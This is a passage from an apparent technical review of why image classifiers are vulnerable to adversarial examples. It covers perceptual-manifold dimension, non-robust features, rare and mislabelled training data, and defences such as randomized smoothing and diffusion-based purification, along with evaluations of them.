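Salvatore and colleagues searched beyond photographs for other points in the cube that a network confidently classifies as a cat. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random static and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the class's probability fastest, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

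They estimate the dimension of a set of samples mainly by the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λ values are the variances along the set's principal directions. Ten equal variances and no others give a ratio of 10. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. Estimates from nearest neighbours were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network scored over 130,000 out of 150,528, and photographs about 20.

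CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, gave a similar result. Its score for "a photo of a bedroom" was above 135,000, and its score for a string of random letters was statistically indistinguishable.

Salvatore and colleagues infer that a network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every image is close to it, including every picture of a dog. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point of the cube to the ellipsoid is approximately

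(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks. The second is the distance that remains in the other directions after subtracting its radius.

For d = 20, the formula gives about 509, close to the 512 between two random points. For d = 3,072 and semi-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, as in the paper's simulation, R is 19.3 and the formula gives 11. Salvatore and colleagues quote about 50, which matches their simulation but not their formula. We solved for the nearest point of the ellipsoid numerically and got about 52. The formula gives too low a value because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, ignoring how far random points stick out along the short axes.

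The larger figure weakens the illustration, because an attack that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3.0. Such an attack normally can't reach even an ellipsoid with the full 3,072 dimensions. The real regions of standard networks are much closer than the toy model predicts, with squared distances near zero.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and farther from random static. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250 and squared distances of about 600. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the three classes with the lowest ratios (80 to 140) were recognisable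 as a deer, a dog and a horse. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, the perceptual manifold of each of these networks has the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so the manifold, like an error pocket, contains a small ball around each of its points inside the cube. The set of images that people see as cats probably has the full 3,072 dimensions too, because people still see a cat after slight changes to any of the pixels. The contrast between 3,060 and 10 therefore compares everything a network classifies as a cat with a sample of cat photographs, not with everything a person would see as a cat.

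The participation ratio doesn't measure dimension in this sense, since it depends on where most of the variance is. A set with a variance of 20 in each of ten directions and 0.001 in each of the other 3,062 has a ratio of 10.3, although it extends in all 3,072 directions.

It also depends heavily on the starting point. All the samples began as static, and in standard networks they needed to move only a short distance, so most of the static is still there. For a million samples of untouched static, the expected ratio is

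D/(1 + D/1,000,000)

which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The measured values for the standard networks are almost the same. By our rough estimate, the nearest-neighbour method would also give a figure of around 500 for untouched static on CIFAR-10. The dimension of these perceptual manifolds is thus mostly that of the noise the sampling began with, which also explains why a string of random letters scored as high as a bedroom.

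A sample has to change much more before a robust network becomes confident. Static has a variance of 1/12 in each direction, or 256 in total. If the ascent added a variance of 300, spread over 80 directions, the ratio would drop from over 3,000 to about 260, even though all of the original static would still be present. A low ratio may therefore mean that the network becomes confident only after large, coordinated changes, which would be a form of robustness. In that case, the correlation between the ratio and robust accuracy is partly built into the method.

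A high ratio doesn't imply vulnerability, as a simple classifier shows. Suppose it labels a picture "light" or "dark" by its average brightness. The ascent raises every pixel by about the same amount and otherwise leaves the static unchanged, so the ratio stays above 3,000. If the average brightness of photographs follows a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can change the label of only a quarter of them. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore 75%, about as high as that of the best defended CIFAR-10 networks, though on a far easier task.

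None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues regard this as support for their hypothesis, because the correlation appeared anyway. But adversarial training could have caused both the lower dimension and the higher robustness. A more direct test would be to train networks for low dimension alone and then attack them.

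### Perturbations that carry real signal

All these explanations assume that adversarial changes move an image into regions where the network's labels mean nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers the main competing explanation, that networks rely partly on faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. In this view, an attack changes these "non-robust features" so that they point to another class.

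The evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which Shamir and colleagues describe. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, then altered every training image slightly so that the network classified birds as cats, cats as deer, and so on. They then trained a new network on only the altered images, using these wrong labels. A person would still see a bird in every image labelled "cat" and a cat in every image labelled "deer". Yet the new network labelled a large share of unaltered cats as cats.

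It is unsurprising that such a network exists, because the first network is already an example. It gives all the altered images their new labels, because the attack was designed to make it do so, and it also classifies ordinary images correctly. This doesn't explain why a new network trained from scratch would learn something similar.

An empty direction can't easily explain this. In the example with two pixel values, suppose the attack shifts x₂ by 0.2. The altered cats are at (1, −0.2) with the label "dog", and the altered dogs are at (−1, 0.2) with the label "cat". The widest-margin classifier for these points puts most of its weight on x₁ and learns that a low x₁ means "cat". Ordinary pictures have x₂ = 0, so the classifier mislabels all of them.

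Faint but real signals produce the observed result. The previous section's example has no empty directions, only one strong coordinate (with a mean of ±2) and 900 weak ones (±0.1). An attack that shifts every coordinate by 0.2 reverses the signs of the weak means but only reduces the strong one to ±1.8. After relabelling, the weak coordinates agree with the new labels and the strong one contradicts them. The best classifier for the altered data gives a weight of −1.8 to the strong coordinate and 0.1 to each weak one. By our calculation, it labels 94% of ordinary examples correctly, although every label it learned from was wrong.

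Shamir and colleagues reply that the dimpled manifold can explain the experiment too. In their account, the first network's boundary for "cat" passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above everything else. The attack moves birds up by 2ε and cats down by 2ε. If the second network's boundary is also ε from its training images, it passes ε below the raised birds, now labeled "cat", and ε above the lowered cats, which no longer have that label. Birds at the original height are then below the boundary and cats are above it, so the second network classifies them as the first did.

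This works only if the second boundary bends the same way as the first, and the altered images don't require that. The raised birds are the only images with the label "cat". If the other classes stay at or near their original height, a flat boundary at height ε separates the birds from everything else. All ordinary images would then lie below it, so the network would recognise no cats. Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours gentle bends, which makes the flat boundary the more natural outcome. They also say their explanation need not contradict that of Ilyas and colleagues.

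Salvatore and colleagues object to explaining adversarial examples by non-robust features, which are patterns people can't see. First, they say that accepting networks' reliance on these patterns gives up on making machine vision work like human vision. That is a reason to want different networks, but it isn't evidence about why current ones fail. Second, they argue that non-robust features alone would not explain why robust networks have perceptual manifolds of much lower dimension. But a network that ignores faint patterns should need larger changes to static before it becomes confident, and this by itself can lower the participation ratio, a measure of dimension.

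The experiment shows that adversarial changes contain some real signal, but it doesn't rule out other components. A network can rely on faint patterns and also have leftover weights in unused directions, and an attack that follows the gradient will exploit both. The model of Haldar and colleagues has elements of both explanations. In it, the network becomes more vulnerable as the number of directions outside the main signal grows, but it puts weight on those directions because they help identify the clusters.

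## Rare and mislabelled training images

The amount of training data varies greatly even within the regions that real images occupy. A dataset may contain thousands of examples of a common kind of picture and only one of an unusual kind, so a network may be easier to fool on the unusual kind. Wrong labels, however, can do the most harm where training images are crowded together.

### Why few images leave a boundary loose

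Suppose that all images lie on a line from 0 to 1, with cats below 0.5 and dogs above it. A classifier can fit its training images with a boundary anywhere between the highest cat and the lowest dog. If 1,000 training images are drawn uniformly at random from the line, this gap is about 0.002 wide on average. With ten images, it is nearly 0.2. The classifier mislabels any image between its boundary and 0.5, and an attacker can alter other images to move them into that range.

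The number of training images in a region depends on the region's probability, not its density, so differences in density among photographs don't show which kinds of picture are rare.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the adversarial examples found in sparse regions to the lack of data there. Their survey also covers evidence that adversarial changes transfer better between models when they move images towards these regions. Networks trained on the same dataset lack the same images, but they could still make different errors, so shared errors suggest that they also extrapolate in similar ways.

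### Distance from the training images

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested whether defended networks fail on images unlike their training data. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, so they passed each image through a network and compared the values in one of its later layers. They scored each test image by its average distance, in these values, to the five nearest training images. Estimating a density from the values worked poorly because each image had hundreds or thousands of them.

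They then attacked adversarially trained networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using only test images that the networks had labelled correctly. On all three datasets, attacks tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The trend was similar whether the layer values came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects images close to the training images and fails on those farther away. The correlation could also arise because an image with unusual features for its class is hard to recognise, and so lies close to the decision boundary however many training images there are.

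Attacks succeeded on 6.4% of images in Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% in MNIST and 37.9% in CIFAR-10. The datasets rank in the same order by the estimated difference between their training and test sets. This is weak evidence of a link, because there are only three datasets and the attacker's limit was different for each.

### Blind spots

Zhang and colleagues use the term "blind spot" for a place where real images can occur and the network labels them correctly, but where the training set has too few examples to make the network robust. To create blind-spot images, they reduced the contrast of test digits and sometimes brightened them. The defended MNIST network still labelled over 98% of the altered digits correctly, but attacks on these digits succeeded much more often than attacks on the originals.

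The table gives the results when the attacker's limit was reduced in proportion to the contrast. We converted the brightness values to the 0-to-1 scale and added the fourth column, which is the sum of the second and third.

| Contrast | Background brightness | Attacker's limit | Brightest possible background | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
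| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The success rate rises steadily with the brightest background that the attacker can produce, and the results with the full limit of 0.30 fit this pattern. Ordinary digits have a black background, so adversarial training with a limit of 0.30 never included a background brighter than 0.30. The network seems to have learned to ignore greys up to that value and not much beyond it.

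The network therefore fails outside the range of its training, as Zhang and colleagues argue. But their distance score hardly changes when the digits are altered, so it does not detect these blind spots, although it predicts failures among ordinary test images. The altered digits do not necessarily have a low density either, since reducing the contrast of photographs generally raises their density.

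Zhang and colleagues write that about half the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. We calculate that their defended network mislabelled 46% of all test images under attack. Their estimate therefore seems to be based on these failures, not on separate evidence that the images are far from the training data.

### Atypical images

A more direct way to find rare images is to remove one from the training set and see whether the network can still label it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, use a memorisation value based on this idea:

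memorisation value = P(correct when trained with the image) − P(correct when trained without it)

The value is near 0 for an ordinary picture of an apple, because the network can learn to recognise it from other pictures of apples. It is high for an image that the network can recognise only after training on that image itself. About 40% of the training images in CIFAR-100 have a value above 0.15, and Xu and colleagues call these atypical. They pair each atypical image with the test images on which accuracy falls by more than 0.15 when that image is missing from the training set.

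Adversarially trained networks learned the labels of nearly all the atypical training images, and the larger of two networks also withstood attacks on almost all of them. Accuracy on the matching test images rose to about 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10% throughout. Low accuracy is partly expected, because these test images were selected for their dependence on a single training example. But the gap between the two figures shows that a network can learn a label from one example without becoming robust on similar images.

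Atypical images also made the networks worse on typical ones. A network trained without atypical images labelled 92% of typical test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 52% on them. With all the atypical images included, these figures fell to 85% and 44%, even though the training set was much larger. Atypical images did not have this effect in ordinary training.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses "misalignment" for cases where a sample is closer to one from another class than to one from its own class. As evidence, Xu and colleagues report that the average "cosine distance" between the features of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the atypical images. However, the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a fall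 in similarity would mean the classes had moved apart.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 tended not to fit the atypical images. An ordinary network labelled 99.98% of its training images correctly, but adversarial training with an L2 budget of 1.0 reduced this to 86.03% and lowered test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%. The training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorisation values than average. Xu and colleagues' network did learn the atypical images, possibly because they trained it until it fitted its training images as well as it could.

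A network that skips unusual training images can misclassify similar images in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues show several examples in which a defended network misclassifies both a rare training image and a nearly identical test image, while an ordinary network gets both right. The advantage of skipping is that the network also ignores some wrong labels, since a training algorithm can't easily distinguish a correctly labelled rare dog from a cat mislabelled "dog".

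### Wrong labels among crowded images

The simplest classifier that fits wrong labels exactly is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. If 1% of the training labels are wrong at random, it copies a wrong label about 1% of the time. An attacker can do much better by moving the image onto any mislabelled training image within the budget ε. If n training images of the same true class lie within ε, and a share η of labels is wrong, the chance that at least one of them is mislabelled is

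1 − (1 − η)^n

For η = 1% and n = 100, at least 63% of images in such a region are vulnerable, even though the rule's ordinary accuracy is still about 99%.

More data make this worse. The chance that at least one training image within ε is mislabelled rises from 9.6% with ten such images to 99.996% with 1,000. The error pockets around mislabelled images shrink as the data become denser, but their number grows, and an attacker has to find only one of them.

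A classifier can solve this problem by smoothing over labels, for example by taking a majority vote among the 11 nearest training images. An attacker then has to find a spot where at least six of the 11 have wrong labels. Among 100 images within ε, the chance that at least six are mislabelled is about 0.05%. If the vote includes more images as the dataset grows, additional data reduce the effect of random labelling errors.

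A classifier can fit every training label and still be accurate. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proves useful limits on the error, on new data, of rules that fit their training data exactly. Sanyal and colleagues prove that such a classifier can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples over a large share of the data. Their theorem assumes that many images fall into a limited number of small balls, each containing only one true class.

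Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove these assumptions. They take a region that holds a share P of the images and cover it with N balls of radius ε/2. If the number of training images is at least

(8N/(Pη)) · ln(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable or wrong on at least P/4 of images. Two images in the same ball are at most ε apart, so a single mislabelled training image can endanger every image of the same true class in its ball. Balls that hold more of the probability are likely to get a mislabelled image sooner.

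One of their examples closely resembles the earlier density pocket. Some images are spread evenly over the whole cube, and the rest are packed into a small cube with sides of ε. Suppose the small cube holds 10% of the images, all of them cats, and 1% of labels are wrong. A training set of 1,000 images will contain on average one mislabelled cat in the small cube, which is enough to make that whole cube vulnerable. Making the rest of the space vulnerable in the same way would take a number of images that grows exponentially with the dimension.

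### Photographs are too far apart

Photograph datasets never come close to having 100 images within ε. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out that two images usually differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel value. Nearest neighbours are closer, but measurements by Yang and colleagues imply that a CIFAR-10 test image is on average about 0.48 from its nearest training image in the L∞ norm, roughly 15 times the usual ε of 8/255.

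If CIFAR-10 images vary in only 26 directions, as one nearest-neighbour estimate suggests, the number of images within a distance r grows as r^26. For an image without duplicates, the nearest neighbour would have to be about 15 times closer to fall within the perturbation budget. That would take roughly 15^26, or 10^30, times as many images as the dataset has. The true number is probably much larger, because photographs vary in more directions at small scales.

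Paleka and Sanyal reach the same conclusion about their theorem. For MNIST with ε = 0.2, they estimate that covering the whole cube would require at least 10^784 training images. By our count, using boxes with sides of 0.2 reduces this to about 10^548, which is still impossible. Digits fill only a small part of the cube, so a better choice of region would lower the number further, but nobody has shown that it falls close to the 60,000 images in MNIST's training set.

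A theorem needs further assumptions about the data or the classifier to guarantee that fitting wrong labels causes vulnerability at realistic numbers of training images. Paleka and Sanyal prove this with points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Even with 1.01^d training points, or about 19 trillion for d = 3,072, a classifier can fit every wrong label and still be robust almost everywhere. It can do this by giving the wrong labels only at the mislabelled points themselves, because almost no new point falls near them.

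### What networks do with wrong labels

Networks become more vulnerable to adversarial examples when they fit wrong labels, even on small datasets. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST after randomly changing a share of the training labels. As the share grew, the error under attack rose much faster than the ordinary test error.

They examined the cause in a simpler dataset built from two pictures, a 0 and a 1. Each of its 4,000 training images was one of these pictures with different random noise added. When the noise was weak, the images of each digit were so close together that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. When the noise was stronger, the network could tell the images apart and memorise the wrong labels. At the strongest noise level, mislabelling some shares of the images greatly raised the error under attack, while the test error stayed close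 to zero.

Crowding therefore protected this network, contrary to the nearest-neighbour calculation. That calculation assumes that the classifier fits every label, but a network's output changes too gradually to give almost identical images different labels, so it has to smooth over the labels where images are most crowded.

Where the network did fit the wrong labels, its adversarial examples gathered around the mislabelled images in the last layer before the output. In pixel space, however, the strongest noise left almost every image too far from every other for the attack to turn one into another. The attack therefore only had to produce the features that the network had learned to associate with a mislabelled image, without reaching the image itself.

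The results on CIFAR-10 also conflict with the theorem's mechanism. In k dimensions, an attacker with four times the budget should need only 1/4^k as many wrong labels to do the same damage. Paleka and Sanyal compared two cases in which the error under attack was 80%. One had 70% wrong labels and a budget of 0.001, and the other had 10% wrong labels and a budget of 0.004. The sevenfold difference in wrong labels implies a dimension of 1.4, which is unrealistically low for photographs.

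They suggest that networks spread the effect of a wrong label through directions in which the data hardly vary. To test this, they trained a network on 50 points in three dimensions, with very little variation in the third, and reversed 10% of the labels. Within the plane of the first two dimensions, only small discs around the mislabelled points were vulnerable, but a step of 0.04 in the third could change the network's label almost anywhere. Tanay and Griffin's weakly regularised support vector machines similarly fitted unusual digits by giving weight to directions in which digits vary little.

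*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also finds that fitting noise can greatly increase the error under attack, even when the true function is robust.

Stopping training early helps keep a network from fitting wrong labels, because networks tend to learn the correct labels first. Adversarial training also helps, but only partly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and adversarially trained a network on it. The network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,000 of the random labels must have been wrong, so the network still learned roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

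### Sparse regions or crowded ones

If the main problem is a lack of training images, errors under attack should be most common in sparse regions, and more data should reduce them. If the problem is that models fit random wrong labels exactly, these errors should be most common in crowded regions, and more data with the same share of wrong labels should increase them.

Human labelling errors complicate this comparison because they aren't random. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that gave each image the label chosen by most of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. Networks that fitted these labels were more robust than networks that fitted the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

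The images that people mislabelled in CIFAR-10 also had higher memorisation scores than average, so they tended to be atypical. Paleka and Sanyal argue that such errors do less harm because few other images are nearby. People tend to confuse similar classes, which may also make their errors easier to fit without distorting the rest of the boundary. In either case, the crowded regions of real datasets probably contain fewer wrong labels than the theorems assume.

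The experiments on real datasets fit the sparse-region account better. Defended networks fail more often on images far from their training data, and Xu and colleagues' networks had a robust accuracy of about 10% on atypical test images. But a shortage of similar images doesn't explain most of the vulnerability. Even the network trained without atypical images failed under attack on nearly half the typical test images. Wrong labels don't explain the rest, since Xu and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 as having very few, and Sanyal and colleagues say that removing them would not be enough to make networks robust.

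## What happens when the density is changed

Most of the evidence so far compares images or datasets that differ in many ways at once. Changing the density and measuring robustness again is a better test of whether density affects robustness, but changing the density usually changes something else too. Xiong and colleagues note that most studies of data and robustness examine one property at a time, although properties such as dimension and class separation are hard to change independently.

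### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues rewrote the pixel values of whole datasets in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, then trained and tested new networks on each version. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. Larger values of p push pixels away from mid-grey, until at p = ∞ every pixel value is 0 or 1. Values of p below 2 pull pixels towards mid-grey. The table shows accuracy on test images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for the attacks.

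| Saturation p | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original pictures and p = 16, robust accuracy nearly doubles, while the accuracy of an ordinary network falls by only 2.1 points.

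Smoothing the MNIST digits replaces each pixel with the average of a small square around it whenever that average is brighter, which gives the strokes grey edges. With an attack budget of 0.3, robust accuracy fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% on digits smoothed with squares of 8 by 8 pixels. Rounding every pixel to black or white instead raised it to 98.1%. Ordinary networks scored between 98.5% and 99.3% on all these versions.

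When Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 pictures brighter or darker, ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same but robust accuracy varied considerably. Two collections of similar photographs could therefore give different robustness scores just because the cameras had different exposure settings.

### Why saturation helps

Saturation squeezes the data together and raises the density where its curve has a slope below 1, and spreads the data out where the slope is above 1. By our calculation, saturation with p = 4 squeezes pixel values that are more than 0.125 from mid-grey and stretches the rest.

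But the gain in robustness has a simpler explanation. At p = 16, a pixel value of 0.55 becomes 0.87 and 0.45 becomes 0.13, so few pixels are left between those levels. A classifier can first round each pixel to black or white, which removes almost every change of up to 8/255, and every such change if the pictures are already fully rounded. Smoothing has the opposite effect because it adds grey pixels that an attacker can make round to either black or white.

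Ding and colleagues came closer to changing the density alone in another experiment, where they only shrank the contrast of digits towards mid-grey. Reducing the original digits to 0.932 of their contrast multiplies every density by about 10^24, because each image has 784 pixels, yet robust accuracy only fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. Reducing the rounded digits to 0.790 of their contrast left robust accuracy at 98.5%. Their pixel values were then 0.105 and 0.895, still too far from the midpoint for an attacker with a budget of 0.3 to push them across. The overall level of density therefore seems to matter little, but this test can't show whether unevenness matters, because shrinking multiplies all the densities by the same factor.

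They chose these contrasts to test whether the distance between classes explains robust accuracy. The shrunken digits had the same average distance between classes as digits smoothed with 5-by-5 squares, but robust accuracy on the smoothed digits was only 89.6%, so the average distance can't explain the difference either.

They also ruled out proximity to the corners of the cube, where an attacker has less room, as the reason saturated pictures are robust. For fully rounded CIFAR-10 pictures, the volume of allowed changes is smaller by a factor of nearly 2^3,000, but letting the attack leave the cube lowered robust accuracy only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

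In theory, robustness can change completely while the density stays the same. An invertible transformation can change how far images are from the boundary, but it can't change the lowest achievable ordinary error, because a classifier can undo the transformation first. Ding and colleagues start with images that evenly fill a cube and label them by the brightness of a single pixel, so only about 6% are vulnerable at 8/255. They then map the two classes onto the images with an average brightness above and below 0.5.

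Such a map can preserve volume, in which case the density is exactly 1 everywhere before and after. The average of 3,072 random pixel values has a standard deviation of only 0.005, and the attacker can shift it by 0.031, so practically every image is now vulnerable even though the density has not changed.

### Filling the gaps with noise

Adding Gaussian noise to images replaces the density at each point with a weighted average of the density around it, which flattens the peaks and fills the gaps. We calculate that with a standard deviation of 0.25, no point can have a density above 2.0 dB/dim, whereas Guth and colleagues estimate that the average photograph has a density of 11.4 dB/dim.

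Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, uses this kind of noise as a defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that get the most common label, and p_B is the share that get the next most common one. If σ = 0.25 and 99% of the copies are labelled "cat", p_B is at most 1%, and R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

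In the proof, an attacker shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p_A and p_B, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For two classes, R is the distance to that boundary, as in the formula Ford and colleagues used to predict where errors would be. Cohen and colleagues turn the formula into a guarantee, because no other arrangement of the errors would help the attacker more.

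The exact shares are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance that a stated guarantee is false. This takes 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The next table gives their ImageNet results.

| Noise σ | Correct without an attack | L2 radius | Correct with a guarantee at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
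| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small for images with 150,528 values. The usual L∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change of L2 length up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

More noise allows larger guarantees but loses detail. Suppose two kinds of picture differ only in 100 pixel values, by 0.2 each, so they are a distance of 2 apart. With σ = 0.25, the best classifier of noisy copies gets almost all of them right. With σ = 1, it gets about one in six wrong if both kinds are equally common. If one kind is instead more than about seven times as common as the other, the classifier labels most copies of the rarer kind as the more common kind, so the majority vote mislabels every picture of the rarer kind.

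Voting over noisy copies improves robustness because the attacker has to change the labels of a large share of the copies with one shift. A single noisy copy is still easy to attack. By Ford and colleagues' theorem, if a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, most copies still have an error within 2.33σ. A smoother density alone does not explain the gain, since Cohen and colleagues show that if the original classifier has a flat boundary, voting doesn't change any of its labels, however much the noise fills the gaps.

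The network also has to train on noisy pictures, because they barely overlap with the clean ones in image space. So the method simultaneously changes the density, the number of directions in which the data vary, the training set and how the label is chosen.

### Moving attacked images back towards the data

Purification leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. PixelDefend worked this way, and Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced its generator with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, takes a possibly attacked image x and mixes it with Gaussian noise:

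x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, adding a little fresh randomness at each one, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

For CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses about a tenth of the full noising process. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, we calculate that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 of the range from black to white. This is more than five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise removes the subject of the picture, so robust accuracy rises and then falls as the noise increases.

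With an ordinary classifier, DiffPure had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that Nie and colleagues listed. DiffPure's robustness also depended less on the type of attack. It withstood 70.9% of L2 attacks of length up to 1, while one network trained against L∞ attacks withstood only 19.2%.

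### Stronger tests of purification

A gradient attack on DiffPure has to work out how each pixel affects the final label through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving another equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a chain with fewer denoising steps. They also averaged the gradients over 20 random runs, because the purifier gives a different result each time.

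| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, standard set of attacks, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, standard set of attacks, direct gradients | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, repeated gradient steps, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, repeated gradient steps, direct gradients | 46.84% |

Much of the robustness originally reported was therefore due to a weak attack. The robustness of another diffusion purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. The higher figure came from an attack that computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works against simple filters but not against diffusion purifiers, because they alter even clean images substantially.

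DiffPure held up much better against small L2 changes. At a length of 0.5, Lee and Kim still measured a robust accuracy of 79.45%.

Later tests found further weaknesses. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a limited attack on a diffusion purifier. Under attack, the purifier was still correct, on average, on 28.1% of the images it had labelled correctly before, with a worst-case estimate of 14.1%. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors, and the computation required remains an obstacle to reliable testing. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, still uses approximate gradients where full ones can't be computed, and measures robust accuracy on 512 images.

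### Whether purification restores the image

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purified images are farther from the clean originals than the attacked images were. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. An index of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796, so the change was visible.

The added noise makes this almost unavoidable. When Guth and colleagues gave their denoiser greyscale ImageNet pictures with noise of about the same strength as DiffPure's, its best estimates were off by 0.050 per pixel (root mean square), or 13 brightness steps. A purifier that draws a random plausible picture instead of the best estimate should be off by √2 times as much, or 0.071. The distance Liu and Wei measured on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 0.066 per value. The noise destroys more detail than the attack changed, and the diffusion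 model has to generate new detail to replace it.

Liu and Wei also tested whether attacked images become easier to classify when their distribution is moved closer to that of clean images. Purification brought the two distributions closer, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, but across purifiers and noise levels, robustness was not consistently higher when the distance was smaller. This is evidence against low density as the main cause of the errors, though the distance compares whole sets of images and does not measure the density of any one image.

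Liu and Wei attribute the measured robustness to two effects, the larger of which is randomness. It causes about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as the attack does, so an attacker follows gradients from runs that differ from the one that will decide the label. In a test they cite, the attacker knew the random numbers in advance, and robust accuracy fell to 16.8%. This may not be a fair test of a defence, since a real attacker can't know fresh random numbers. But it is a better test of the idea that moving images towards the data corrects them, because it removes the protection that randomness gives.

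Purification also compresses clouds of similar images. With the random numbers fixed, a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The more a purifier compressed such clouds, the more robust it was in tests with fixed randomness. Liu and Wei attribute the compression to the slope of the learned density, which draws nearby images together. This mainly reduces changes that take an image off the data manifold and leaves changes along the manifold largely intact.

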